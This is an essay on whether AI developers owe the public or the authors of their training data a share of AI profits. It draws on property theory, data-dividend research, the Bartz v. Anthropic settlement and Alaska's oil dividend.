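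The test does show that individuals are often easy to replace. In the same interview, Alperovitz points out that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed for a patent on the telephone on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell's. In Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's story of the secret forceps, a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, independently invented a similar device and published it. If one AI company had never existed, its competitors would probably have built something similar before long. So a company may deserve credit only for bringing the technology forward by some months or years. This doesn't settle whether the rest of the value should go to the public, to customers or to the competitors who were close to building the same thing.

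Simon's calculation still supports a modest point, that founders who say they earned everything they have are wrong. In the example, people would produce 10 units without inherited knowledge, and the other 90 are a joint surplus, produced by their work and that knowledge together. It doesn't follow that the public owns all 90.

### Knowledge that runs out for nobody

Paine's landowner keeps other people off the field. Knowledge is non-rival, and many philosophers of property think this makes all the difference.

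The English philosopher John Locke held that people can come to own things by working on them, as long as they leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, interprets this condition, the Lockean proviso, as a ban on making other people worse off by taking away their chance to use something. Taking a grain of sand from Coney Island harms nobody because plenty is left, but someone who takes the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes for the water. Nozick thinks a medical researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals anyone can buy may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because he hasn't made the chemicals scarce.

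An AI developer seems to be in an even better position than the researcher, because data, unlike chemicals, doesn't get used up. Furendal considers a sceptic who compares data to a stream. A company that builds a hydroelectric plant owns the electricity, and the water flows on to anyone who wants to build another plant. The sceptic adds that developers mix their own labour with the data, as Locke required, by cleaning it and paying people to improve the model's answers.

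The proviso also doesn't help a translator who has lost work to a chatbot, because Nozick says explicitly that it doesn't cover the harm people suffer when someone acquires materials and then competes with them.

Paine and Nozick both make compensation depend on a loss. Paine held that nobody should be worse off than if they had been born before civilisation began, and he believed that millions of Europeans were. Nozick, discussing a similar proposal by the French socialist Charles Fourier, accepts that compensation might be due, but only to people for whom civilisation is a net loss. On either view, most people have no claim to compensation for the copying of public web pages, because it has caused them no loss.

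One reply draws on Mill's observation that even where water is plentiful, few waterfalls may be suitable for driving machinery. When there aren't enough for everyone who wants one, he noted, people will pay to use them. So the owner of a hydroelectric plant might well owe rent for the site. But in AI, the scarce things are chips, electricity, skilled staff and perhaps an early lead. Rent for those would not be payment for published knowledge, which is as plentiful as the water.

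A better reply is that people charge for non-rival goods all the time, including AI developers. Letting one more person copy a finished model would cost the developer almost nothing and leave its own copy intact. Developers who charge for access therefore can't consistently claim that nobody may ever charge for a non-rival good. They do need to recover the cost of training, but that justifies only prices that cover the cost and the risk, and a windfall is by definition more than that.

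Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght make a claim of this sort in their 2017 book *Basic Income*. In a passage that Furendal quotes, they describe the taxes that fund a basic income as fees that producers pay for using what everyone has received collectively. Producers could owe such a fee even if their use caused no one a loss, but only if what they use has an owner with the right to charge for it, and this is the hardest part of the argument to establish.

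### Everyone had the same library

OpenAI's competitors could read the same papers as OpenAI. If two start-ups used the same public research and one failed, the research can't explain why the other became worth more than a trillion dollars. Standard economics also gives reason for doubt, because when every competitor can use something for free, competition tends to pass its value on to customers through lower prices. Any profit that remains must come from something the competitors don't have.

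Simon would answer that societies commonly give some members better access to social capital than others, through family and other privileged connections. Van Parijs's proposal also concerns gifts that people receive unequally, and van der Veen's *Why auntie's boring tea parties matter for the fair distribution of gifts* examines how Van Parijs would share out the proceeds. Unequal access is a good reason to tax the advantages of someone who went to an excellent university and met investors there. But it changes the complaint from one about anyone's use of the common stock to one about unequal access to it.

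Another answer is that inherited knowledge may multiply the differences between people's efforts. Suppose one person puts in twice as much effort as another, and call their efforts 1 and 2. If inherited knowledge adds 9 to what each of them produces, they produce 10 and 11, and the difference comes entirely from their own effort. If it instead multiplies their effort by ten, they produce 10 and 20, and the difference is ten times as large. Multiplication seems more realistic for software, where a small improvement can reach a billion users over a network that somebody else built. So inherited knowledge can help explain why being slightly ahead is worth so much, even though it can't explain who is ahead.

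Daly draws the stronger conclusion that the difference between what a technology executive and the office janitor contribute is very small compared with what both get from inherited knowledge. That would be a powerful argument for more equal pay if we could separate their own contributions from that of inherited knowledge, but we can't when the two multiply each other, for the reason Mill gave.

### What the dead leave behind

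Leibniz and Boole are dead, so nobody can pay them. Under Arneson's rule about gifts, nobody owes them anything if they gave their ideas away. If they didn't, we can no longer ask them what they wanted.

The philosopher Hillel Steiner avoids this problem by arguing in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) that dead people have no rights, and therefore no right to decide who gets their property. On his view, whatever they owned becomes unowned when they die, and everyone alive has an equal claim to its value. Paine also chose to collect his tenth at death, but for a more practical reason, which was that the previous owner no longer needed the money and the new one had not yet received it.

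Steiner's argument works better for houses than for ideas. Only one household can live in a house, so there has to be a rule about who gets it or its value. Everyone can use Boole's logic at once, and everyone is already free to do so. If an equal share of an idea is the freedom to use it, the AI companies haven't taken anyone's share.

The argument has much clearer consequences for personal fortunes made from AI. When founders and early investors died, any shares they hadn't already given away would go into a common fund instead of to their children. The sum could be huge but might take decades to arrive, and the same rule would apply to fortunes made in other businesses, such as supermarkets.

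Much of what goes into a model is too recent to be an inheritance from the dead. Most of the text on the web is recent, and Google's engineers designed the transformer in 2017. The claim to an inheritance is stronger for old mathematics than for the recent work that sets today's AI apart from earlier software.

### Needing something and owning it

The fact that AI companies needed this knowledge doesn't establish that they owe everyone a return on it. One also has to show that the knowledge belongs to everyone. A surgeon can't operate without eating, but that doesn't entitle the grocer to a share of the surgeon's earnings. Gravity and sunlight are also necessary for everything people produce, and no one is owed a return on them.

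Daly thinks so because no individual created it, so nobody deserves to benefit from it more than anyone else. But something can be common in two ways. The English language is common because anyone may use it without asking. A house that four sisters inherit is common because each owns a quarter, and if one moves in, the others can ask her for rent. Daly's reason fits both cases, so it doesn't settle in which sense inherited knowledge is common.

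Published science looks more like the language. Its authors made it public so that others could use it, and no one has had to pay humanity a fee for using calculus. The history of Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on sharing in the benefits of science, gives some support to a stronger claim. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that the French jurist René Cassin, who helped draft the declaration, regarded science as part of the common heritage of mankind. But a government can give people the benefits of science through hospitals and schools without treating them as part-owners of every company that uses science.

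The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard objected to the idea of a share for society. In a passage quoted by the Mises Institute, he calls it double-counting, because society is just the individuals in it and the market has already divided the income among them. Simon's answer to this kind of argument was that market payments would settle the matter only if markets were perfectly competitive and nobody received benefits without paying for them, and he thought real societies come nowhere near this. For example, a teacher whose pupil founds a company gets only a salary. Simon is right about the unpaid benefits, but Nozick's neighbours also provided an unpaid benefit with their public-address system, and that didn't give them ownership of anything.

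The best defence of Simon relies less on showing that the public owns the gains than on doubting that anyone else has a full right to them. He saw no moral basis for a right to keep everything one acquires through economic activity, and he acknowledged that this was a question of value, not fact. If he is right, a society may set its tax rates as it thinks best, and AI companies can't complain that a high rate takes what is naturally theirs. This would justify allowing a tax on them, but it would not show that they owed the public anything before the government passed it.

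### Bakers and surgeons

Bakers depend on ovens, refrigeration and arithmetic that other people invented, and surgeons depend on anaesthesia and centuries of research in anatomy. If AI companies owe 90% of their income because they use inherited knowledge, bakers and surgeons seem to owe it too.

Simon accepted this, which is why he proposed a flat tax on all incomes. Alperovitz and Daly focus on richer people. Alperovitz suggests an annual wealth tax of 2% on the richest 5% of American households to replace student loans with grants, but it would fall on property developers as much as on AI investors. These authors intend the argument to apply this widely, but its breadth is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to show that the builders of AI owe something special.

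AI may differ from other work in how much of human culture it uses, but the difference is one of degree. Furendal writes that models consume and repeat all of human culture, or at least the part that exists in digital form, while a baker uses only a sliver of it. A large public library or a search engine also draws on most of human culture.

A more promising difference is the size of the windfall. Alperovitz thinks Gates would have gone on building Microsoft even if the government had told him in 1980 that he could keep no more than $1 billion. This is a believable guess. Economists call payments beyond what is needed to get work done "rents", and Alperovitz thinks they are especially common at the top. A 90% tax would probably close the bakery, because the baker would stop working without most of that income. A tax on the windfall alone would not stop the work, at least if investors were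 sure of keeping their ordinary reward for risk.

That would justify charging AI companies more than bakers, but the 90% would no longer affect the amount. The charge would depend on the size of the windfall, regardless of whether it came from inherited knowledge, good luck or a shortage of chips. The amounts may also disappoint people who expect a large dividend. A 2% tax on all of Anthropic's stock, at a value of $1.75 trillion, would raise $35 billion a year, or about $4 for each person alive. Alperovitz's tax would raise less from that stock, since people outside the richest 5% of American households own many of the shares.

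### Was the data cheap only once?

In reply to the sceptic's argument about the hydroelectric plant, Furendal concedes that copying data doesn't remove it, but argues that AI companies enclosed the digital commons at a moment that won't recur. The internet was full of good human writing, and almost nobody had thought to charge for its use as training data. By 2024, reports suggested that the leading companies had already used most of it.

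He gives two reasons why others won't get the same chance. AI-generated text is filling the web, and models that train on the output of other models may suffer "model collapse", in which errors multiply quickly. AI also takes income away from news sites, whose journalists wrote some of the best training material. The writing from before about 2022 will remain, but people may not add much to it. If this is right, the first AI companies leave less good training material for those that come later.

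Developments on the web since then largely support him. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites unless the owners allowed them. Some forums and publishers now sell access. A newcomer therefore has to pay for or do without material that earlier companies collected for free, though old collections such as Common Crawl are still available.

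His worry about synthetic data, meaning data that AI models generate, has held up less well. Collapse is a danger mainly when models train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output, and developers have learned to filter it, mix it with human writing and give models tasks whose answers a computer can check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could become much better at mathematics through trial and error on such tasks, without training on solutions written by people. By 2026 models were producing new mathematics. Human writing still matters, since DeepSeek started with a model already trained on an enormous amount of it, but developers can now improve models without finding more of it.

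In a footnote, Furendal suggests that if everyone owns the original data, then everyone arguably also owns the AI-generated data that companies make from it. By that reasoning, everyone would also own any textbook whose author learned the subject from older textbooks, which raises the problem of the baker again.

Even if the cheap data really was a one-time opportunity, the people who lost something are mostly those who would have used it later, such as a rival company or a university laboratory. Their loss is the extra cost of getting the data now. In a hypothetical case where an early developer spent $100 million collecting its data and a newcomer must spend $2 billion, the early developer's advantage is $1.9 billion, or about a thousandth of Anthropic's market value. The farmer in Malawi, who was never going to train a model, has lost at most the lower prices that more competition might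 have brought.

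## Training data and the people who produced it

Most of the people who wrote the text used to train today's language models are still alive, so a company could in principle pay them. This makes the argument from the social production of knowledge more practical than the argument from common inheritance. Its supporters need to show only that many people made the inputs to a model and that each of them should get a fair return, not that everyone owns the stock of human knowledge. Builders would also owe more under this argument than under fair play, because they would owe contributors a share of the gains as well as help with the running costs.

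### Data as labour

The idea of paying people for their data is older than ChatGPT. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier proposed that people should receive a small automatic payment whenever a company used information they had supplied. In 2018 Lanier, Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, the economist Glen Weyl and two colleagues called this idea "data as labour". They complained that technology companies treat data as exhaust that people give off in daily life and anyone may collect. They preferred to see it as work that deserves pay and that people would do better if they were paid.

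A single writer has almost no bargaining power with an AI company. As Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) point out in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, a model performs about as well without any one person's data, so the company can ignore a threat to withhold it. To address this, Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner proposed data unions, which would bargain for large groups of people at once.

A market in training data now exists, but little of the money reaches the people who produced the data. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly announced data deals. Only six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the data. The deals with published prices totalled $677.3 million, and the only revenue-sharing deal with a published sum was worth $2,500. Reddit sold data licences worth $203 million and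 paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

Reddit's $203 million in data licensing contracts would have come to less than $3 each if split equally among the roughly 73 million people who used the site daily at the end of 2023. In *Radical Markets* (2018), Posner and Weyl imagined that a family of four might earn more than $20,000 a year, but they assumed that AI would become a large part of the economy and that contributors would be strong enough to claim most of the industry's income.

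The comparison with labour works better for future data than for text that already exists. Employers pay wages to get work done, but people wrote their forum posts without being paid. Employees who enjoy their work still deserve their salaries because their employers promised to pay them, whereas Reddit promised its users only a place to post. The case for past writing therefore needs a separate argument that contributors should get something back even when nobody agreed to pay them.

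### Farmers, fishers and children

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base their second "tree of knowledge" argument on fair reciprocity. To support the premise that every contributor should get something back, they cite the philosopher John Broome's principle that stronger claims require more satisfaction than weaker ones, but weaker claims still require some. Someone who contributed a little should therefore receive something.

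An obvious objection is that some people seem to have contributed nothing. AI research happens in a few places, and it is hard to see what a fisher on a remote island, a subsistence farmer or a small child has done for it.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that the argument may not cover everyone unless people also own some of the earth's natural resources in common. If they do, the fisher could claim a return on the minerals in the chips. But that claim would repeat Paine's argument, and the payment would be for copper and lithium rather than for knowledge.

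In practice, they still propose spreading the benefits to everyone, because nobody can trace each contribution and we can be confident that people all over the world have made some. They suggest basing children's share on the duty to keep the practice of science healthy, since children will one day sustain it.

This is a good reason not to require each person to prove their contribution, but it gives little support for equal payments, because we often know something about who contributed more. A person who has edited Wikipedia for fifteen years has surely done more for language models than someone who has never been online, even if nobody can measure either contribution. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how much people should get and whether the shares should be equal. For the fisher, the argument supports a payment mainly because the errors made by leaving people out would outweigh the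 money saved.

### The cost of writing it again

The best-known attempt to price training data is Kandpal and Raffel's *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025). For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they compared the cost of training each model with the cost of paying people to write the same amount of training text from scratch.

They kept the estimate low on purpose. Their imaginary writers produce 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate

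cost of a 70,000-word novel = 70,000 ÷ 30 ÷ 60 × $3.85 ≈ $150.

The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, whereas its publisher actually spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition.

Kandpal and Raffel estimate that paying for the text used to train a large model would usually have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the computing. The ratio was 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained very cheaply. For eight of the ten organisations they looked at, all of which had trained large models, the data would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue, and for three it would have cost more than all of it.

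Williams concludes from this that the training materials are responsible for most of a model's value, and that the work inside companies like OpenAI is incidental. That doesn't follow, because something can cost a great deal to replace without being worth that much. Commissioning every hotel review on the web would be enormously expensive, and nobody would do it. A developer facing such a bill would have bought less text and chosen it more carefully. The estimate also covers writing the text once, but many companies have trained on much the same web pages, so if they split the cost, each would owe only part of it.

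Kandpal and Raffel show that developers got training data for free that took an immense amount of human effort to produce. Their method values text at roughly a fifth of a cent per word, so someone who has posted 100,000 words online over the years might get a one-time payment of about $214.

### Formulas for dividing the money

Paying by the word would reward people for writing a lot, whether or not their writing helped the model. Many supporters of a "data dividend", a share of AI profits for the people who supplied the data, would prefer to pay each person according to how much their data improved the model. Vincent, Li and colleagues simulated this with ten datasets, including product reviews, medical records and pictures of clothes, in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (2019).

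Researchers estimated how much worse each model would do without a given piece of data. Some pieces made the model worse, so the researchers needed a rule for turning negative scores into payments. Suppose four people have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −10. One rule adds 10 to everyone's score and pays in proportion, which gives the first three people 36%, 33% and 30% of the money. Another rule counts negative scores as zero, which gives the first person 67%, the second 33% and the others nothing.

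The choice of rule had just as large an effect in the simulations. Vincent and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone gets the same, to 100, when one person gets everything. When each person had supplied one piece of data, the first kind of rule produced nearly equal payments. Other rules produced an index of around 80, about twice the figure for incomes in the United States. With reviews from Amazon and Yelp, even a flat rate per review produced very unequal payments, because a few people write a large share of the reviews. But when the researchers added up each reviewer's scores before applying the first rule, the index never rose above 1.6.

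Some rules also favoured particular groups. In one simulation based on census records, the median man received 2.5 times as much as the median woman. The models were small and handled tasks such as spotting spam. Even so, the researchers' shortcut for estimating each item's effect was unreliable for the neural network they tried. A formula for pricing one person's posts in a modern language model would deserve even less trust.

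### One firm and nine authors

The Shapley value may seem a more principled way to divide the gains. Each participant's share is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. For example, one firm and nine authors might together make a product worth 100.

If all ten participants are essential, there is no product until the last one arrives, and that person adds the full 100. Each comes last in a tenth of the possible orders, so each gets 10.

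If the authors count as a single block, there are only two participants. Each comes second half the time, so the firm gets 50.

If any one author is enough, the firm adds 100 unless it comes before all the authors, so it gets 90.

| Assumption | Firm | Each author | All nine authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are essential | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| The authors count as one block | 50 | 5.6 | 50 |
| Any one author would do | 90 | 1.1 | 10 |

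AI training lies between the extremes. A developer can drop almost any single writer with no noticeable effect on a language model, but couldn't have built the model without any writers. In the example, if the product needs at least five of the nine authors, the firm gets 50. When there are many authors, the firm's share is roughly the proportion of them it could do without. Nobody knows that proportion for a real model, and it changes as developers learn to do more with less text.

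The number of participants also matters. If the authors are interchangeable, forming a union raises their total from 10 to 50, as supporters of data unions hope, but if every author is essential, it cuts their total from 90 to 50. If a second firm could make the product equally well, the union would get 67.

Contributors may have a good claim to some share, but knowing who contributed isn't enough to calculate an exact percentage. Someone first has to decide who counts as a participant and who could replace whom. Depending on those choices, a company and a writers' union could both use the Shapley value honestly and calculate contributors' shares as different as 10 and 90 percent.

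### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest payment so far to people whose work an AI company copied came from a lawsuit. In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. It later bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, and paid contractors to cut off the bindings and scan the pages.

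In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered these activities separately. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law for certain unlicensed uses. He called it "exceedingly transformative", and the authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their books. He also held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each scan replaced a printed copy that Anthropic had bought and then discarded. But he ruled that the company had no right to fill a permanent library with pirated copies, some of which it kept after deciding never to train on them. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), a post on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes a passage in which Alsup doubted that piracy would be lawful even if a company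 used the copies for training and deleted them at once, though the case didn't require a ruling on that.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, at about $3,000 each, and AP (2026) reported that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. A book qualified only if it had a standard book number and was in one of two pirate collections that Anthropic had downloaded. The owner also had to register it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before the download or within three months of publication. These conditions excluded many foreign and self-published books.

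The money goes to whoever holds the rights. Self-published authors can keep all of it, while the default for traditionally published books is an even split between author and publisher, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*. Some authors dispute their shares. Albanese (2026), in *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process*, describes a complaint from the textbook authors' association that the claims process burdens authors more than publishers, who have more staff and money.

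The first payments, of $2,203.56 per book, went out in late November 2026 and covered about 70% of each award. The rest depends on a final $450 million from Anthropic, which was due within 30 days of its stock market listing, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). The court set aside roughly $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, and two law firms it left out have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

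The settlement is compensation for piracy, not a share of AI's gains, although Williams counts it as most of the money now likely to reach the people who built the commons. Suppose Anthropic pirated one novelist's book but never trained on it, and bought a used copy of another novelist's book and trained every version of Claude on it. The first novelist could claim about $3,000, and the second would get nothing. A scheme for sharing gains would pay the second novelist and not the first.

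The settlement amount doesn't depend on Anthropic's success either. US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or about $72 billion for 482,000 books, and the company paid to avoid that risk. Authors would have had the same claim if Claude had failed, and they receive nothing more now that the company is worth over a trillion dollars. The settlement is less than 0.1 per cent of a $1.75 trillion valuation.

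The ruling on training doesn't bind other courts, and the settlement ended the case before an appeal. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (Yamada, 2026) reviews the other decisions. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in a similar case, but limited the decision to the evidence before the court. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research tool on summaries from its competitor Westlaw. That tool didn't generate text, so the decision may not apply to chatbots. The *New York Times* case against OpenAI is still pending.

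### A right to charge for learning

Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which may also produce competitors for today's authors. If that comparison is right, writers have no more reason to charge an AI company than to charge a school.

Philosophers have looked for a morally important difference between a person learning from a work and an AI model training on it. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, discusses a proposal by James McIntyre. On one version, creators have a strong right to control uses of their work, but a human reader's freedom of thought outweighs that right, and a model has no such freedom. McIntyre doubts that creators' right is that strong, and would prefer to let website owners ban AI crawlers the way a gallery bans photography. Bozenhard replies that this leaves artists dependent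 on platforms such as Instagram, whose owner itself trains AI on their posts.

Bozenhard suggests that human artists can be held responsible for how they use other people's work. We praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer and blame a plagiarist, but we can't praise or blame a model in that way. This is true, but the people who choose the training data can be held responsible for their choice. Even if this difference between artists and models justifies restricting AI training, it doesn't show that a developer owes money for training it has already done.

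Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, rely more on scale. They argue that a rule that made sense for human readers may not make sense for AI systems, which process vast amounts of material far faster and more cheaply than people can. They propose a "learnright", a new exclusive right to license AI training that copyright holders would have in addition to their existing rights. They expect licensing markets to then give creators a fair share of the revenue.

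A developer would pay no more for such a licence than the work saves it. Alsup noted that Anthropic could have trained its models without books like the plaintiffs' by spending more on staff writers, engineers and electricity. A large library of good books might save a developer a considerable amount, but one blog would save it almost nothing. The blogger would also be hard to pay, because most web pages carry no machine-readable record of who wrote them, as Kandpal and Raffel observe.

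A learnright would therefore probably help large publishers most. It would do nothing for teachers or miners, who are also contributors under the argument from social production. Chan and colleagues propose a public trust that would collect data from the web, license it to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue, and pay the money into funds for artists and others who maintain the commons. The trust would not need to trace individual authors. They cite a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs that supports the country's musicians. Unlike a share of profits, a percentage of revenue would bring in money even while developers made losses.

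The trust would have bargaining power only if developers couldn't get the same text elsewhere, and they already have copies of much of the web. They could also train abroad. Yamada explains that Japanese law generally lets companies analyse copyrighted works without permission, as long as the purpose isn't to enjoy them, and gives authors no right to opt out. To enforce a learnright, a country would probably have to apply it to every model sold there, including those trained abroad.

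### Wages, taxes and useful products

A defender of the companies can argue that contributors have already been compensated. Teachers and engineers received wages, governments collect taxes, and everyone can use the products.

Wages are a better answer to the claim that earlier workers are owed a share than critics sometimes allow. A teacher whose pupil founds an AI company gets no share of the profits, but keeps the salary if the company fails. People who accept fixed pay give up a chance of large gains in exchange for security. This answer doesn't cover people who wrote on the web without pay.

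Historical evidence supports the answer about useful products. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They captured around 7% at first, and competition then cut their extra profits by about a fifth each year. Almost all the rest went to customers, mainly through lower prices.

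The 2.2% figure is an average over half a century, and AI companies may keep a much larger share. If all of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion value were extra profit of this kind, and if that profit were 2.2% of the total benefits, those benefits would be about $80 trillion. Either investors expect Anthropic's products to be worth that much, or they expect the company to keep a larger share than past innovators did.

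Users already seem to be gaining a lot. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was about $98, which came to about $97 billion for 82 million users over 2024. Stanford University's AI Index put the figure at $172 billion a year by early 2026. People find such questions hard to answer accurately, and the totals leave out losses to those who compete with AI. Still, $98 a month is nearly $1,200 a year, far more than the one-time $214 for 100,000 words of online writing.

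One reply is that a benefit to customers is not a payment to contributors. A restaurant still has to pay the farmer who grew its food, even if the farmer likes to eat there. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh can't fully rely on this reply, because they propose to settle the debt by spreading benefits to everyone, including people who contributed nothing. A free chatbot does some of that. On their view, the remaining complaint is about how much people get and who misses out, starting with the two billion people without internet access.

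### When the product takes the contributor's job

Average gains are little comfort to a translator who has lost most of her clients. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, surveyed its members and other authors. Yamada reports that more than a third of the translators who responded said they had lost work because of generative AI, and over 40% said it had reduced the value of their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower.

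Translators have helped build language technology for decades. Agencies store their work in databases called translation memories, which make excellent training data because they pair each sentence with its translation. Translators who correct a machine's output create more training data, because their corrections show where the machine went wrong. Google's researchers first tested the transformer on translating English into German and French. Yamada grants that most of a language model's training data is not translation, but argues that translators are losing work to systems trained on their past labour.

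A company could answer that it, or someone before it, paid for the work. Translators usually sign over their rights to the client. But few translators who signed such contracts twenty years ago could have known that their work would also help train a competitor, and their fees probably didn't reflect that use. Yamada wants future contracts to require separate consent and payment for AI training, and wants collecting societies like those in music to distribute the money. Neither proposal would do much for translators who no longer own the rights to their old work.

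A translator's loss of her job and her contribution to an AI's training data support different claims. Suppose two translators lose their jobs to the same chatbot, but only one has work in its training data. They need the same help with retraining and rent. If the one whose work is in the data deserves more, it is because the company used that work, and the extra amount should depend on what the work contributed.

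That amount is probably small compared with the income from a lost career. Suppose she translated half a million words a year for twenty years and all ten million are in the training data. Those words would be worth about $21,000 at Kandpal and Raffel's deliberately low rate. She could easily lose more than that in a year without work.

Courts may treat competition from AI as part of the legal wrong. In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that training could fail the fair use test if it led to a flood of works that compete with the originals, although the plaintiffs hadn't proved this. Damages on that basis would depend on lost sales, so they could be much larger than a payment by the word. They would go only to people who could show that a company had copied their work and that they still owned the rights, which many translators can't do.

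An equal dividend would avoid these problems of proof, but it would give the translator the same amount as the former clients who now get their translations almost for free.

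## Alaska's oil dividend

Since 1982 Alaska has paid every eligible resident a yearly share of its oil wealth, and several proposals for AI funds are modeled on this scheme. It also closely resembles Paine's ground-rent, because private companies exploit a resource that belongs to everyone, and everyone gets the same payment in return.

### How the fund works

In 1967 oil companies discovered an enormous field at Prudhoe Bay, on state-owned land. Two years later, when Alaska's entire budget was $124 million, companies paid the state about $900 million for the right to drill there. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) recounts that legislators soon spent the money. Residents worried about relying on oil revenue that might dry up, and in 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that created the Alaska Permanent Fund, a sovereign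 wealth fund.

The amendment requires the state to save at least 25% of its mineral royalties and lease payments. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, a later law raised this to 50% for leases issued after 1979. The rule doesn't cover taxes on oil companies, which go into the ordinary budget. If a barrel is worth $80 and the royalty is one-eighth, the state receives $10 and saves $2.50 or $5 of it, depending on when the lease was issued.

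The state may never spend these deposits. The investment earnings go into a separate account, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority, up to 5% of the fund's average value over five years. For the budget year that began in July 2026,

maximum draw = 5% × $79.9 billion ≈ $4.0 billion.

The fund was worth $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026, according to the corporation's press release *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). A month later it was worth $87.9 billion, probably because the state had taken its yearly draw. In the twelve months to June it made $10.1 billion on its investments and received only $535 million in royalties. Most of its new money therefore comes from shares, bonds and property around the world, and very little from oil.

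Adults and children get the same dividend, provided they have lived in Alaska for at least a year. Noncitizens qualify if they are refugees or permanent residents, but people who were in prison for a felony during the previous year do not qualify. For decades a legal formula divided about a tenth of the fund's earnings over the previous five years, or roughly half of an average year's earnings, equally among the recipients. The lowest dividend under this formula was $331, in 1984, and the highest was $2,072, in 2015. In 2025 more than 600,000 people got $1,000 each. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) gives the latest payment as $1,200, including $200 for energy costs.

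### Fifty dollars for every year

Alaska originally planned to pay people according to how long they had lived there. Under a 1980 law, each adult would receive $50 for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state. In the first year, someone who had lived there since 1959 would get $1,050, and someone who had lived there for one year would get $50.

The Zobels, a married couple who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. They won in the trial court but lost in the Alaska Supreme Court by three votes to two. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in their favour, eight to one, in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982).

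The state had offered three reasons for paying residents more the longer they had lived there. The larger payments would encourage people to stay. They would also encourage prudent management of the fund, because residents who expected to share equally with a growing population might press for the highest possible immediate returns, which would require riskier investments. And they would reward residents for "contributions of various kinds, both tangible and intangible".

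Chief Justice Warren Burger replied that the first two reasons could at most justify counting years of residence from 1980 onward, since paying people for the 21 years before the law passed could not have persuaded anyone to stay in Alaska during those years. He held that the remaining reason, rewarding contributions, was "not a legitimate state purpose." If a state could pay dividends by length of residence, he reasoned, it could set taxes and university fees the same way, and divide its citizens into an ever-growing number of permanent classes. Burger also thought the argument about contributions was an odd one for Alaska to make, and quoted a state legislator who had pointed out that newcomers helped build the pipeline that brought in the money.

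Justice William Brennan added that one can tell almost nothing about what a person has done for the state from how long they have lived there. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that the plan was unconstitutional, but only because it disadvantaged people who moved from other states. She thought a state could reasonably reward real contributions, for example by paying people for the years they had volunteered in community organisations. Alaska's plan did this badly, because a recent arrival might have contributed far more than someone born there.

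The lone dissenter, Justice William Rehnquist, thought the state had good reason to be grateful to its earlier residents, and that a legislature could rationally decide to recognise their contribution. Before the oil money arrived, a small population had paid for roads, police and schools across an area a fifth the size of the other mainland states.

Alaska paid its first dividend in June 1982, the month of the ruling. Each eligible resident got $1,000, and each year's dividend since has been the same for everyone eligible. In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to New Mexico, which had limited a tax exemption for Vietnam veterans to those who had lived in the state before a certain date.

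### Paying contributors or paying members

*Zobel* doesn't prevent AI companies from paying contributors. It restricts how American states treat their residents, and even a state may pay a road builder more than a resident who built nothing. The money in *Zobel* already belonged to the state, and the parties disputed how to divide it among equal citizens.

The Court's worry about permanent classes therefore matters most if the gains from AI belong to everyone, as the common inheritance argument claims. A national AI dividend that paid people every year according to how many words they had posted online before 2022 would be a strange way to divide common property. Someone who had posted on forums for twenty years would collect it for life, and a child born in 2026 could never qualify.

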